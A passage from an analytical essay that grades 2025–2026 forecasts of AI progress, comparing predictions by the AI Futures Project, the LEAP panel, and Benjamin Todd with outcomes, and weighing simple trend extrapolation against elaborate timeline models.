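| Field | Task she gave an 80% chance | August | Task she gave a 20% chance | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
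| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Math Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

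Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of the year. Three or four were done by mid-August, and another was close. This pace was slightly faster than she had forecast, and she estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She would have reached a very different conclusion if she had looked at only one of these fields.

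### Noise, learning or overreaction?

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, mainly because the model was rebuilt, and then to 2027, mainly because of evidence about AI. The published record shows that the group corrected its own mistakes, then found that the corrected model predicted progress that was too slow.

There is also some evidence that Kokotajlo updated too slowly. In December, he added a year to the model's dates, partly out of caution. But he also had private information suggesting earlier dates, and wrote that he expected his next update "to be towards somewhat shorter timelines." A median can drift in a predictable direction without any error, but a forecaster who expects to move earlier on average should usually make part of that move immediately. All three of his revisions in 2026 were toward earlier dates, but this is weak evidence on its own, because three revisions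 would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance if each direction were equally likely.

The November revision is the most likely case of overreaction. In August, Lifland's percentiles implied roughly a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. The chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by then must have been lower, because it comes later in the team's model. Yet by November he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher by that date was more likely than not. Under Carlsmith's limit, he should have thought in August that such a large increase had less than a 40% chance. The limit allows such an increase, but the whole team made the move within days, mainly on the basis of a single report whose most informative parts METR could not publish.

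Tadepalli calls people's reactions to that report "suspiciously asymmetric". This is only partly fair to the whole record, because Greenblatt lowered his odds after GPT-5 and the AI Futures Project counted slow horizon growth against its own scenario.

### What panels and surveys got wrong

Larger groups mostly underestimated AI as well. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which puts the same questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with what happened. He concluded that all three groups had underestimated progress, though experts had done so less than superforecasters and the public.

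| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panelists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
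| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd attributes some of his errors to how he extrapolated the trend. Early in 2025, it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also expected scores to rise in equal steps of percentage points, although going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

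The five misses are much weaker evidence against the forecasters than five independent errors would be, because faster progress in AI would have pushed all of them in the same direction. The two largest were on mathematics and coding benchmarks, where AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. That forecast would get a Brier score of 1.73, where 2 is the worst score and always forecasting 50% gets 0.5.

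The results of such surveys also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey cited with the December model, AI researchers' median forecast for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Forecasters who start from expert opinion should therefore give it little weight once they have even a modest amount of direct evidence.

Some experts expected too much of AI. Todd found that AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months usually took 6 to 18. His own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Experts also expected far more uplift than the laboratory trial with novices showed.

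*AI 2027* was also too fast overall. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had superhuman coding arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. By August, the team had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Revenue, however, exceeded the scenario's prediction. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

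Forecasters have a much worse record outside technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and teams of AI agents, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed. Forecasts of when AI will cause serious harm need both kinds of prediction, because governments, companies and defenders affect the outcome, so they are likely to be less accurate than capability forecasts.

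### Simple curves against elaborate models

Critics of the AI Futures Project argue that its forecasting models add complexity without adding accuracy. The available data come from a few dozen AI models and fit many different curves about equally well, so the modelers' assumptions largely determine the date. Kokotajlo's own figures support this. In December, his model gave 2029 for an Automated Coder on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. With a plain exponential and everything else unchanged, it gave 2034, or 2030 if the doubling time was also shortened to the recent figure of about four months.

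Early results fit the simple curves better. In March 2025, the longest 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes. The table extrapolates from that figure at METR's two doubling times and compares the results with the curve that accompanied *AI 2027*.

| | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 45 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Doubling every four months | 1 hour 41 minutes | 2 hours 23 minutes |
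| *AI 2027* curve | Over 4 hours | Over 4 hours |
| Measured | About 70 minutes | At least 3 hours |

In February, the measured value lay between the two exponentials, and the *AI 2027* curve was more than three times the measured value. By April, the measured value was above both exponentials. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so small differences mean little, but the seven-month curve clearly rose too slowly. Simple extrapolation did well only when forecasters chose the right years to fit, and in early 2025 there was a good case for either range of years.

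The scenario's curve matched performance on everyday work much less closely than it matched results on METR's tests. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 114 times as long as Google's. A simple extrapolation of benchmark results has the same weakness, because both start from the same kind of test.

The modelers reply that extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart also requires assumptions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that it assumes computing power and research staff keep growing as before, AI's contribution to research doesn't change the pace, and every doubling is equally hard. Growth in computing power could slow, which would bend the curve down, and automation could bend it up. A detailed model puts a number on each assumption, so critics can change it and see how the forecast changes. The modelers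 agree with the critics that extrapolated trends have probably done better historically than intuition alone.

The events of 2026 give this reply some support. A plain curve fitted to models' scores has no term for AI speeding up research, so it can't be used to predict the acceleration that METR reported, whatever its cause. *AI 2027* did include such a speed-up. The AI Futures Project calculates that, on METR's estimate, this part of the scenario is five months behind reality, even though the scenario's time horizons were far ahead of reality. The elaborate model included the right mechanism, but its numbers were badly wrong. It predicted progress that was too fast at first and, after the model was rebuilt, too slow.

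The team now publishes simple extrapolations alongside its full model. One extends the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development is automated, and puts the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone in late 2027, well after the full model's date of February 2027. When the team also required the full model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the model's date moved later, because the speed-up had grown more slowly than in most of the simulations. One extra assumption about the recent past can therefore noticeably change the full model's forecast without affecting the simple extrapolations.
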